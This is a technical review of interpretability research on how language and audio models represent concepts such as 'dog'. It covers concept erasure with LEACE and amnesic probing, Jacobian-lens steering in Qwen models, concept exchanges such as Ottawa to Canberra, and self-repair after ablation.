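The same researchers tested whether changing a direct parent also changes the levels above it, and they report the most detail for places. They steered a city in Llama 3.1 8B towards a country on another continent, for example moving Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then favoured the new country in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the region and continent stayed correct 85% of the time. An edit at one level can therefore have sensible effects at higher levels. However, the continent often changed when the country did not, so the model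 was probably not inferring the continent from the new country. For dogs, a similar edit might make a model stop treating a poodle as a mammal while still calling it a dog.

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how context changes a model's representation of a concept. They compared the activations of about 1,000 words after a neutral phrase and after a phrase about, for example, the word's sensory properties. The change differed from word to word, and in the models they report in detail, no single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation.

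Context probably affects the concept of a dog less than many other concepts. Concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. Both correlations were modest, between about −0.2 and −0.4.

Hu and colleagues used the pattern of movements in one model to predict movements in another with accuracy well above chance, but they did not change any activations to see the effect on the output. They also report that models resemble one another more than they resemble word2vec, and conclude that co-occurrence cannot explain the shared geometry. Their finding is still compatible with Nava and Wyart's results, because activations in context can contain much that word2vec lacks while the arrangement of dog, mammal and animal comes from word statistics.

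### Removing the dog step or the whole dog direction

Suppose a model followed the geometry exactly, with animal = (2, 0, 0), dog = (2, 1, 0) and cat = (2, 0, 1). The step from animal to dog is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to animal. Dog and cat have a cosine of 0.8, which comes entirely from the animal part they share. This is the same overlap as in the earlier example with cats, where it had no explanation.

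A researcher could remove only the step, or ablate the whole dog direction. For cat, the second calculation is

(2, 0, 1) − (4/5) × (2, 1, 0) = (0.4, −0.8, 1)

where 4 is the dot product of cat and dog, and 5 is the squared length of dog.

| | Before | Dog step removed | Whole dog direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Cat | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | (0.4, −0.8, 1) |
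| Animal | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (0.4, −0.8, 0) |

Removing only the dog step turns a dog into an unspecified animal and leaves the cat unchanged. Removing the whole dog direction cuts the cat's animal component from 2 to 0.4 and gives the cat a negative amount of the dog step. The cat keeps its own step, so the model might still identify it as a cat but be less likely to classify it as an animal.

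The comparison text determines which of these a researcher removes. The difference of means between dog text and text about teapots or tax law includes the animal part, so it is close to the whole dog direction. Comparing dogs with cats alone gives (0, 1, −1), and ablating that turns both animals into (2, 0.5, 0.5), so the model could no longer tell them apart. If the comparison text covered ten animals, each with its own step, the cat would keep 99% of its step. A wide range of other animals is therefore a good comparison for dogs.

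Park and colleagues make a similar suggestion for sparse autoencoders. Features for animal, mammal and bird overlap heavily and may be hard to separate, but features for animal and for the steps below it, such as the step from mammal to dog, would be perpendicular. Clamping the feature for that step to zero would then suppress dogs without changing the animal part.

### LEACE and amnesic probing

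Concept erasure methods find what to remove from labelled examples and do not assume a hierarchy. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the average activation the same for examples with and without the concept. Let δ be the difference between the dog average and the non-dog average, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. Then

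a′ = a − δ (δᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Once the average activations for dog and non-dog examples match, a linear classifier trained in a standard way, such as logistic regression, can detect dogs no better than one that ignores the activations. Among all linear edits with this guarantee, LEACE changes the activations least on average. The guarantee applies to the examples used to compute the edit and to the layer edited.

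LEACE can leave information about a category that a nonlinear classifier can use. For example, a coordinate might be 1 for pet dogs, −1 for police dogs and 0 for everything else. If the two kinds of dog are equally common, the average is 0 both for dogs and for everything else, so LEACE changes nothing. But the coordinate's square is 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else. Later feed-forward blocks compute nonlinear functions, so the model itself might be able to recover the category.

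Correlated concepts cause another problem. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, illustrate it with an imaginary language in which "walk" is always plural and "go" always singular. Erasing the direction for singular and plural achieves little, because the verb alone determines the number. The only way to remove all the information is to erase the verbs too. Similarly, a model that retains the concept of a kennel could still have a good clue that a text concerns a dog. Removing every such clue would also mean removing kennels, leads and sheep farming.

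Guerner and colleagues measure erasure as if the concept and everything else varied independently. By this measure, LEACE found a single direction that held much of the information about verb number in English, and erasing it left other information relatively untouched. They could also use one direction to control verb number in two language models, but the same approach failed to control grammatical gender in French. Verb number and grammatical gender are both narrower and more clearly defined concepts than dogs.

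Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model uses a concept that a classifier can detect in its activations. The researcher trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the direction it found, and repeats this with new classifiers until they fail. The model then continues from the edited activations, and the researcher compares its predictions with those it makes when the same number of random directions are removed instead. This is a termination experiment in Zou and colleagues' sense.

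This method's guarantee of erasure is weaker than LEACE's, because it depends on the failure of the particular classifiers the researcher trained. Many rounds of removal can also erase unrelated information. But unlike LEACE's formula alone, the method can provide evidence about what the model uses. If the model gets much worse at questions about dogs than it does after random removals, it was relying on something in the removed directions.

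### Predictions for suppressing dogs

If the geometry holds in the layer that a researcher edits, removing only the dog step should leave a model able to answer that Rex has lungs, because that follows from his being an animal, but unable to answer reliably whether he barks or meows. Its answers about cats should not change. Removing the whole dog direction should also make the model worse at identifying Rex as an animal and at answering questions about cats. An experiment on an audio model compares judgements about dogs with judgements about animals in this way.

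Removing the whole dog direction should do the most damage to the categories closest to dogs. Suppose that "animal" has a squared length of 4 and each step below it has a squared length of 1. A cat shares both the animal part and the mammal step with a dog, and would keep 31% of its squared length. A bird shares only the animal part and would keep 47%. Wolves should lose the most if the model follows zoology, but cats might if it follows which words appear together. Measurements of overlap in image models are also relevant to this prediction.

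Breeds should cause leakage under either method. A poodle is (2, 1, 0, 1), with the fourth coordinate for its own step. Removing the dog step leaves (2, 0, 0, 1), which still identifies it as a poodle and an animal. Removing the whole dog direction leaves (0, 0, 0, 1), which still identifies it as a poodle but no longer as an animal. Either way, the model could still use what it had learned about poodles in particular, such as their curly coats. If it had also learned directly from text that poodles bark, it could still output that fact, even with nothing left in the activation to mark them as dogs.

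## Removing the dog direction from a model that hears barking

If a model represents a dog as an animal plus something extra, a researcher should be able to remove the extra part and leave the model able to recognise an animal. In *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant experiment with recordings of barking. They removed, added and exchanged a dog direction inside Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an Alibaba model that accepts sound, pictures and text. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes two main parts, a Thinker that generates text and a Talker that generates speech. The researchers changed only the Thinker, whose language decoder has 28 layers, numbered L0 to L27.

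### How the Jacobian lens turns a word into a direction

The dog direction came from the Jacobian lens, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 for reading activations as words. A model scores each token by applying a fixed output vector to the final activation. These vectors don't suit activations from earlier layers, which the remaining layers have yet to transform. The lens uses a single matrix in place of those remaining layers.

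That matrix is an average of Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, in which each entry gives the change in one coordinate of a later activation per small change in one coordinate of an earlier activation. The table differs from one input to the next, so the lens averages it over many prompts and token positions. Wang, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 text prompts and computed a matrix W and an offset b for each of eight layers between L0 and L24. Each pair maps an activation h to an estimate of the activation at L26, the second-last layer:

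h̃ = Wh + b

Let v be the output vector for the token "dog". Apart from the constant offset, the lens's dog reading is v·(Wh), which equals (Wᵀv)·h. The vector

d = Wᵀv

is therefore a dog direction at the earlier layer itself. For example, suppose that W turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1), and that v = (1, 0). The two activations then have dog readings of 2 and 1, so d = (2, 1).

This direction depends on one word's output vector and the model's average sensitivities, whereas the 2023 dogs vector depended on examples that a researcher chose to represent dogs. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the averaging favours directions whose effect is large, stays steady over the following tokens and is similar in different contexts. A way of representing dogs that matters only in unusual contexts would mostly cancel out in the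 average.

Wang, Liu and colleagues checked whether a lens computed from text would work on sound. At L24, the estimated and actual L26 activations had a cosine similarity of 0.820 and gave the same top word in 98.5% of cases. The match was worse at earlier layers, so readings there are less reliable.

### Removing, adding and exchanging

With u as the dog direction scaled to length 1, the researchers made two changes:

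h′ = h − β(h·u)u (ablation)

h′ = h + α‖h‖u (injection)

Setting β to 1 gives ordinary ablation, and setting it to 2 reverses the dog component. In an injection, α sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length.

The exchange uses a dog direction and a cat direction, both unscaled. The researchers found the amounts a and c for which a·d_dog + c·d_cat comes closest to h, then swapped the two amounts. With a strength γ, this gives

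h′ = h + γ(c − a)(d_dog − d_cat)

Suppose the first coordinate stands for dog, the second for cat and the third for everything else:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, β = 1 | (5, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 3) |
| Ablation, β = 2 | (5, 1, 3) | (−5, 1, 3) |
| Exchange, γ = 1 | (5, 1, 3) | (1, 5, 3) |
| Exchange, γ = 1.5 | (5, 1, 3) | (−1, 7, 3) |
| Injection, α = 0.06 | (0, 0, 10) | (0.6, 0, 10) |

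An exchange at strength 1.5 overshoots a straight swap, leaving a negative amount of dog and more cat than there was dog originally.

### Recordings, tasks and matched controls

The main experiments used 600 recordings: 200 of dogs, 200 of cats and 200 of other sounds. The last group had 190 environmental sounds without animal calls and 10 calls from other animals. The researchers gave the model seven tasks:

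| Task | What the model had to do | Reading or editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Output "ready" whatever the sound | Reading |
| Loudness | Choose quiet or loud | Reading |
| Event count | Choose one sound event or several | Reading |
| Species | Choose dog, cat or other | Both |
| Vocalisation type | Identify the kind of call, not the species | Editing |
| Sound description | Describe the recording briefly | Editing |
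| Animal/other | Choose animal or non-animal | Editing |

The researchers needed to compare removing the dog direction with an equally large change in another direction, as in the experiment on memorised quotations, which used a shuffled vector. Ablating a random direction would be an unfair comparison, because an activation has so little along it that removing that component changes almost nothing. A norm-matched control makes the two changes equal in size. If removing the dog component moves the activation by 5 units, the control also moves it by 5 units, but along a different line.

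Wang, Liu and colleagues used two control directions. They used a random direction perpendicular to the dog direction to test for the effect of size alone, and the lens direction for "vehicle" to test whether any word's direction would have the same effect. They matched the sizes when they compared final answers and when they compared tasks. In an earlier layer-by-layer test, they matched the sizes of the injections but not of the ablations.

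### Reading "dog" during a question about loudness

Before changing anything, the researchers checked whether the lens could detect dogs. In a first test on 50 dog recordings and 50 others, they ranked every token in the model's vocabulary by its reading at L24, just before the answer. The median rank of "dog" was 55 for barking and about 53,000 for other sounds. "Animal" ranked even higher for barking, with a median of 1, compared with 58.5 for other sounds.

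They then used all 600 recordings. The prompts for the fixed-response, loudness and event-count tasks did not mention dogs or barking, and the species task served as a comparison. The table gives the difference in average reading between dog recordings and the rest. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen dog recording has a higher "bark" reading than a randomly chosen non-dog recording, where 0.5 is chance.

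| Task | Difference for "dog" (95% interval) | Difference for "bark" | Separation by "bark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | 1.133 to 1.403 | 0.554 | 0.865 |
| Loudness | 0.475 to 0.613 | 0.249 | 0.824 |
| Species | 3.508 to 3.800 | 0.881 | 0.957 |

So "dog" was still readable when the model only had to judge loudness, though the difference was about seven times as large when it had to name the species. The dog recordings came from a different collection than the other sounds, so a trained classifier might tell them apart partly by background noise or microphone quality. This matters less here because nobody trained the lens to separate the two sets.

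This evidence is only correlational, but it shows that information about the dog reaches the last position before the answer even when the answer doesn't require it.

### Effects on scores and on final answers

In the species task, the researchers changed one layer at a time at the last token before the answer. Effects were close to zero at L0 and L8, grew from L20 and were largest at L24. Full ablation at L24 lowered the score for "dog" by 2.806 on average, which cuts its odds against any word with an unchanged score by a factor of about 17. Injection at α = 0.03 raised the score by 1.279. An exchange at strength 1 lowered the dog score relative to the cat score by 4.799 for dog recordings and raised it by 4.396 for cat recordings.

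Far fewer final answers changed than these numbers might suggest. The table covers only recordings for which the unmodified model gave the starting answer.

| Change at L24 | Change of answer | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the dog component | Dog to something else | 14 of 191 |
| Reverse the dog component | Dog to something else | 53 of 191 |
| Inject dog, α = 0.06 | Other to dog | 20 of 180 |
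| Equal push along "vehicle" | Other to dog | 0 of 180 |
| Equal push along a random direction | Other to dog | 1 of 180 |
| Exchange dog and cat, γ = 1.5 | Dog to cat | 93 of 191 |
| Exchange dog and cat, γ = 1.5 | Cat to dog | 1 of 190 |

The injection result is good evidence that the direction can cause the model to answer "dog", because pushes of the same size in other directions changed at most one answer. The evidence that the model needs the direction is much weaker. With the dog component completely removed, the model still answered "dog" for 177 of 191 recordings. The attention blocks in the three layers after the edit could still bring in information from earlier tokens. As Barez and colleagues point out, unchanged behaviour after a removal does not show that the removed information was unused, since the model may have a second copy or another way to reach the same answer.

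Reversing the component changed almost four times as many answers as removing it, but this is weaker evidence that the component is necessary. Recordings of barking may never produce a strongly negative dog reading, so the reversal may have added a new signal as well as removing the original one.

The exchange switched far more answers from "dog" to "cat" than from "cat" to "dog", although the average scores moved by similar amounts in both directions. Wang, Liu and colleagues do not explain this. The model may have been surer about cats. If the effects on scores grow in proportion to the strength, an exchange at 1.5 would move the difference by about 7.2 for dogs and 6.6 for cats. That would erase a lead of 7 for "dog" but not a lead of 12 for "cat". Some cat recordings may also have moved to "other", which this count leaves out. Either way, a researcher who tried the exchange only on dogs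 would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

A broader edit to the same model gives stronger evidence of necessity, though not for dogs specifically. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, looked for neurons (single coordinates inside the feed-forward blocks) that responded distinctively to an animal both in recordings and in sentences such as "This is the sound of a dog". Switching off 1,745 of these neurons, or 0.3% of the total, at every token was enough to lower accuracy on nine animal sounds by more than a tenth. Accuracy on emotion, gender and language did not fall that far until they had switched off about 36,000.

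Those neurons were less effective at steering the model towards a chosen animal. Pushing them towards one label worked better than pushing random sets of neurons for only four of the nine animals. The model's recognition of animal sounds therefore seems to depend on many small contributions across its layers, which would explain why removing one direction at one token changed so few answers.

### Why "animal" did not move

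The most important comparison for category suppression is between tasks. For each recording, the researchers measured how much further the dog direction moved the relevant score in the expected direction than the matched controls did. They counted a result as support only if the score itself moved the right way and the advantage remained statistically significant after correction for 240 tests. The average advantages at L24 were:

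| Task | Score measured | Removing dog | Adding dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | "dog" against the other options | 0.767 | 1.185 |
| Vocalisation type | "bark" against the other options | 0.119 | 0.214 |
| Sound description | "dog" | 2.502 | 2.432 |
| Animal/other | "animal" against the other option | −0.117 | −0.180 |

The first three tasks met the criteria for both operations at both L22 and L24, but the last task met them for neither operation. Removing the dog component from barking did not lower the score for "animal" more than the controls did. Adding it to environmental sounds did not raise that score more than the controls did, even though adding "vehicle", one of the controls, should lower the score if it has any effect.

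This result is consistent with a model that represents the wider category separately. The high rank of "animal" in the first reading test also supports this, since the model had a strong reading for "animal" that could survive the loss of "dog". If categories are treated as vectors, the result looks like removing only the step from animal to dog, because removing the whole dog direction should have weakened "animal" too.

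However, the way the lens builds its directions suggests a more modest explanation. If the lens is accurate, adding an amount t of the dog direction changes the score of any word k by

t(d_k · d_dog)

For "dog", this is t times the squared length of the direction, which is always positive, so the method was bound to have some effect on the species and description tasks. The effect on "bark" is more informative because it shows that the edit also affects a related word, although only weakly. For "animal" to gain on "non-animal", the dog direction would have to overlap more with the direction for "animal" than with the one for "non-animal". The null result may mean only that these directions do not overlap in that way near the output, in which case it does not show how the model works out that a barking thing is an animal.

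The decision about "animal" might also happen earlier. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment on SALMONN, another model that takes sound and text, using 1,000 animal recordings and the question "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13, the researchers subtracted the output vector of the real animal's name and added that of a different animal's name. Replacing a mammal with a non-mammal made "yes" less likely, the reverse made it more likely, and stronger edits had larger effects. Changing the particular animal in an intermediate layer can therefore change a judgement about a wider class. This result is compatible with that of Wang, Liu and colleagues, who only removed or added an animal rather than replacing one with another. Still, it makes it risky to extend the null result at L24 to earlier layers.

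### One word, one token and a late layer

Each edit changed one token at one layer. The last token before the answer is a sensible choice. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (Chen, Huang and Lee, 2026) replaced the sound with silence and found that restoring activations at that token did the most to bring back correct answers. In two earlier Qwen audio models, information from the sound began to affect the text tokens only in the last third of the layers.

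Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried three earlier tokens, including the middle and end of the recording, and found far less support there. The recording's own tokens may still carry information about dogs. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) restored clean activations at the audio tokens of a newer model, Qwen3-Omni. This corrected all 10 answers tested when done in the early layers, 9 in the middle layers and none in the last fifth of the network. By then the model had already moved the information needed for its answer elsewhere, so a late edit at those tokens should have little effect.

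Another difficulty is that removing the dog direction in the late layers is not very different from directly lowering the score of the word "dog". Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found that the lens becomes more accurate towards the output, where a position mostly prepares the next token. Ostrow and colleagues note that the Jacobian also comes closer to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The dog direction therefore becomes nearly the same as the output vector for "dog". L24 is only two layers from the lens's endpoint. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that in text models the same kinds of edit have a strong effect in a band of middle layers, where they can also affect answers that take several steps.

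The direction came from a single English token, so it may miss "puppy", "hound" and words in other languages. Missing other languages matters particularly for Qwen models, because when Fan and colleagues read Qwen3-Omni's activations during English recordings, 38.5% of the top words were Chinese. If Qwen2.5-Omni behaves similarly, part of its representation of a barking dog could lie along the direction for the Chinese word for "dog", which the ablation did not target.

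The lens was computed from text alone. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) argues that giving every position equal weight in the average suits a language model because every position holds text. It builds a different lens for models that also take images. A lens computed partly from sound might likewise give a better dog direction, especially in the earlier layers where the text lens fitted poorly.

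The unmodified model performed poorly at classifying vocalisations and describing sounds, so for those two tasks the researchers rely mainly on changes in scores. The evidence about final answers comes mostly from the species task. A stronger test of whether removing "dog" leaves "animal" intact would apply the edit at every token from a middle layer onwards, then ask, for each recording, which species is calling and whether the caller is an animal at all.

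## Removing or exchanging a concept in the middle of a question

A question can depend on dogs without mentioning them or having "dog" as its answer. To complete "The young of the animal that guides blind people is called a", a model has to get from guiding blind people to dogs, and from dogs to "puppy". If removing the dog direction stops the model from answering "puppy", the edit has affected more than its use of the word "dog". Exchanging the dog direction for the cat direction is a stricter test, because the model should then give one particular wrong answer, "kitten". Three studies from 2026 ran tests like these, mostly on concepts other than dogs, and all used the Jacobian lens or a variant of it to turn concepts into directions.

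### Removing the concept a question depends on

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* compares an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, with two models that run the same layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 runs a few layers once, then a core of four layers 16 times, then a few more layers once. The researchers took questions that each model answered correctly and removed the direction for a concept the answer depended on, such as the country in a question about its capital. They edited every token across many layers (24 to 48 of Qwen's 64), whereas the audio experiment changed one token at one layer.

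The table shows the share of answers that stayed correct.

| Directions removed | Qwen3.6-27B (36 questions) | Ouro-2.6B (42) | Huginn-0125 (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| An unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The answer | 53% | 19% | 0% |
| Ten leading directions of each activation | 64% | 0% | 4% |
| Ten random words | 97% | 88% | 93% |

Each model gave 10 to 12 fewer correct answers when the concept was removed, although the removed word was not the answer. This is evidence that the models use these directions for inference. The 100% result for the control with an unrelated word is weaker evidence than it appears, because that control was not norm-matched, unlike the controls in the audio experiment.

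The ten directions removed in the ten-direction ablation do not all belong to the concept, so the ablation is not a clean test of whether a concept is spread over several directions. The researchers first ran the model normally and found, for each layer and token, the ten word directions that together best reconstructed the activation. They then ran the model again with those ten removed. For a question about Canada's capital, the ten could include "Canada", "city" and "Ottawa". Removing the answer's direction alone reduced Huginn to 0% and Ouro to 19%, so the collapse in the fourth row may have little to do with the concept.

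Qwen lost only three more answers with ten directions removed than with one. Even 50 word directions accounted for only 4.3% of the variance in its activations on average, compared with 21.5% in Ouro. This lens may therefore miss much of what Qwen uses to answer.

Experiments on Ouro also show that a model can rebuild a removed concept. When the researchers removed the concept only during the second of Ouro's four loops, all 42 answers stayed correct. When they removed the ten leading directions in that loop, only 6 did, so the later loops could restore one missing direction but not the full set of ten.

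The researchers observed the recovery more directly when they exchanged concepts instead of removing them. In failed trials where they made the exchange only in the second loop, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 among all tokens at the end of that loop. By the end of the fourth loop, its median rank had fallen to 44 and the original answer was back at rank 1. Continuing the exchange through all the remaining loops raised the success rate from 21% to 38%. It worked in 33 of 48 trials with countries, 24 of 48 with animals, 16 of 48 with months and none of 48 with numbers. Doubling the strength of the exchange reduced the overall rate to 7%.

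### Exchanging concepts in 2,400 trials

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) reports 2,400 exchanges in each of five models with 8 to 70 billion weights. The test uses 1,200 pairs of unfinished sentences that hint at a concept without naming it. One sentence describes an object with enough gravity to trap light and stops before naming its boundary, so the model should identify a black hole before answering "event horizon". Both sentences in a pair are about the same property of different concepts. A pair for dogs could combine the sentence about guiding blind people with "The young of the animal that purrs is called a". Each pair gives two exchanges, in this example dog to cat and cat to dog.

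A name like "black hole" takes several tokens, so the lens has no single direction for it. The researchers therefore asked the model to remember the named concept, in a prompt that ended with an unrelated sentence about Paris. They subtracted the typical activation at each position in that sentence, then averaged the results to get a direction. To check the method, they split 500 one-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and used it to derive a direction for each split word. In at least 98% of cases, the closest of the 500 words' lens directions was the one for the original word.

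For the trial from dog to cat, the edit would be

h′ = h − (h·v_dog) v_dog + β v_cat

where both directions have length 1. The strength β is the size of the cat component when the model reads the sentence about purring, so the researchers did not tune it to produce the result they wanted. They removed the original concept at the last 12 tokens of the sentence and added the new one at the last few, in several layers.

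The researchers also tried each half of the edit separately, and added a random direction at the same strength. They counted how often each answer was among the model's ten most likely continuations. The table gives the ranges across the five models for the original lens.

| Edit | New answer in top ten | Original answer in top ten | New answer in, original out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and add | 27.6–60.2% | 3.8–31.8% | 15.7–59.0% |
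| Add only | 20.1–58.0% | 8.3–48.7% | 6.8–54.9% |
| Remove only | 3.9–5.4% | 30.0–43.2% | 1.0–1.7% |
| Add a random direction | 1.7–4.8% | 89.6–97.4% | 0.8–1.6% |

With a variant of the lens designed to read early layers better, the full exchange promoted the new answer in up to 60.9% of trials. A random push of the same size almost never did, so the direction of the push matters. Adding the new concept accounted for most of the effect, and also removing the original concept raised the rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points. The removal mainly eliminated the original answer.

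The row for removal alone shows the test closest to suppressing dogs. In more than half of the trials, the original answer fell out of the top ten, which suggests that the model could no longer make the inference. However, the random control covers only additions, not the removal of a random component of the same size, so disturbing the model in general may account for some of the loss.

Both studies tested Qwen3.6-27B. Removing a concept left 72% of the model's answers correct in the first study. In the second, the original answer stayed in the top ten only 43% of the time, even though that is an easier standard. The studies used different questions and directions and edited different layers, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

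The result depends on which direction is used for a concept. Gong and colleagues repeated the exchange with directions from an older method, which averages a model's activations just before a concept would appear in text. In Qwen3-14B, the original answer then stayed in the top ten in 91.6% of trials, compared with 16.2% for their own directions. An answer can therefore remain likely only because the researcher removed a poor direction for the concept.

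A successful exchange does not prove that the model reasoned with the new concept. Text about cats often mentions kittens, so a cat vector might raise the score of "kitten" directly. One way to check is to exchange a concept once and then ask several unrelated questions about it.

### From Ottawa to Canberra

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes such a check on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. In the paper's main example, the model is shown a Canadian flag and asked for the capital of the flag's country, and it answers "Ottawa". The researchers tried to make it answer with Australia's capital instead, without changing the image.

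They first exchanged only the directions for the two names, as in the audio experiment with dog and cat. The answer changed to "Australia" when the question was which country the flag represents, but it was still "Ottawa" when the question was about the capital.

The broader edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on the Australian flag with the same question, and record its activations.
2. Choose up to 25 word directions for each country. For Canada, take the activation for its flag and subtract the average for other countries. Find the word direction that best matches what is left, subtract that part too, and repeat. Exclude the names of capitals.
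3. Combine the two sets of directions. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of an activation lying within the combined set.
4. Run the model on the Canadian flag. At every layer of its language decoder, replace the part within the set with the corresponding part from the Australian run:

h′ = (h_Canada − P h_Canada) + P h_Australia

The model now answers "Canberra". The most heavily weighted directions in the set for Canada were those for "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple". Using the name alone had left out the last two. "Maple" was only 116th when the researchers ranked all words by their lens readings, so someone looking at the top few words would not have found it.

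This example changes both the directions and the type of edit. A larger test on pairs drawn from 50 flags kept the replacement operation the same and varied only the directions. For questions about the country's name, replacement along the name's direction worked nearly every time. For questions about the capital, replacement along five directions per country, chosen by the procedure in step 2, changed nearly every answer. Using about eight directions for different forms of the name, including translations, changed fewer than half, so the choice of directions mattered more than the number.

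The replacement copies material from a run in which the model was about to answer "Canberra", so it might carry over part of the answer itself. Excluding the names of capitals reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the remaining directions can overlap with the one for "Canberra".

Questions about other facts provide better evidence of inference. When the researchers changed Ireland to Tunisia, the model gave the capital as Tunis and the currency code as TND instead of EUR. Four of the six answers changed correctly, but the internet domain and telephone code did not. Some questions required a further step of inference. With Canada changed to Greece, the model placed the capital in Attica instead of Ontario. With Denmark changed to Jamaica, it replaced Copenhagen's airport code with Singapore's (SIN), so the edit disrupted the original inference but did not produce the right new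 one.

### Directions that are sufficient but rarely necessary

The same researchers then tested whether the model needs the country's directions. They ran it on a plain grey image, for which it could not name the right capital. They copied the country's part of the activation from the flag run into the grey run to test whether that part is sufficient for naming the right capital, and copied the grey run's part into the flag run to test whether the country's part is necessary.

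With 35 directions per country, the copied part was sufficient to recover about 85% of the answers, but it was both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases. For most flags, the model still gave the right capital after the researchers replaced everything along those directions with what it computes for a grey image.

The same set of directions can change nearly every answer when exchanged but few when blanked. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the name's direction adds 5 to the score for Ottawa, the related directions in the set add 6, and everything else in the model adds 3. Australia's directions add the same amounts to the score for Canberra.

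| Edit | Ottawa | Canberra | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 | Ottawa |
| Exchange the names | 9 | 5 | Ottawa |
| Replace the set with Australia's | 3 | 11 | Canberra |
| Replace the set with the grey image's | 3 | 0 | Ottawa |

The remaining 3 points are outweighed by a strong signal for Australia, but they are enough when there is no competing signal. Removing dogs also leaves no competing signal, so a model that says "kitten" after dogs are exchanged for cats might still say "puppy" after dogs are only removed.

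### Is the concept spread out, or is there another route?

The remaining points in this example could have two sources. The concept might be spread over more directions than the researcher removed. A model could represent dogs partly through the directions for "bark", "kennel" and "lead", which would still hold plenty of information about dogs after "dog" was removed. Alternatively, the model might reach the answer another way, by working out the concept again from the text or by going straight from "guides blind people" and "young" to "puppy".

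If a concept is spread over many directions, removing more of them should disrupt more answers. The flag experiments partly support this, because adding directions such as "maple" made exchanges far more effective. But removing 35 directions chosen for the country left most answers intact. Either the country is spread over many more directions than that, or the model does not depend on them. The ten-direction ablation in the first study is not enough to decide this, because it may also have removed the answer.

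Ouro's recovery after an edit in its second loop is the clearest case of a model recovering a concept by another route. The edit removed the concept's direction, but later loops derived the content again from the original text. Although an ordinary transformer does not run its layers again, its later layers can still respond to a removal.

### How models compensate for a removal

When researchers remove one component of a model, others often make up part of the loss. This effect is known as self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They switched off the attention heads (parts of an attention block) that retrieve the right name, then accounted for the change in Mary's lead over John:

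final loss = direct loss − release − backup − rescaling

The direct loss is the contribution of the removed heads. Release occurs when other heads that normally hold back the favoured name do so less. Backup is the net extra contribution from the rest of the model, and rescaling is a usually small effect of the last normalisation step. In GPT-2 XL, switching off ten heads led to 0.97 units of repair, including 0.51 from backup and 0.32 from release.

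Larger models repaired less of the loss. The researchers compared six Pythia models at a direct loss of 0.5. The smallest, with 410 million weights, recovered all of it and ended slightly better than it had started. The largest, with 12 billion, still had a final loss of about 0.38. This is partly because the smallest model suppressed the right name much more strongly to begin with, so there was more suppression to remove.

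Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair in general is a release of this kind. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict, and varied the strength λ of that signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). The contribution E of a later component followed a straight line:

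E = own + γλ

If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 while the signal is present and +1 once it is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although it seems to start compensating when the signal is removed. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ for other components.

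*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block from an image model with making an equally large change unrelated to what the block computes. The results also suggest that the model's compensation depends on the information lost rather than the size of the change.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, an answer about dogs that survives a removal does not have to come from a second store of knowledge about dogs. Components that normally suppress the answer "puppy" may suppress it less. This can help "puppy" remain the top answer, but it cannot supply the knowledge that a dog's young are puppies, so some other part of the model must still favour that answer. These studies removed heads and neurons rather than a concept's direction, so applying their findings to dogs is an inference.

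The effect of model size also suggests that compensation is only part of the explanation. Gupta and colleagues found that larger models compensate less, so removing a concept should damage them more. But *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* repeated the grey-image test on nine models and found that larger models in all three families depended on the country's directions less often. Both results make sense if larger models already have more information about the country outside those directions, and so have less need to compensate.

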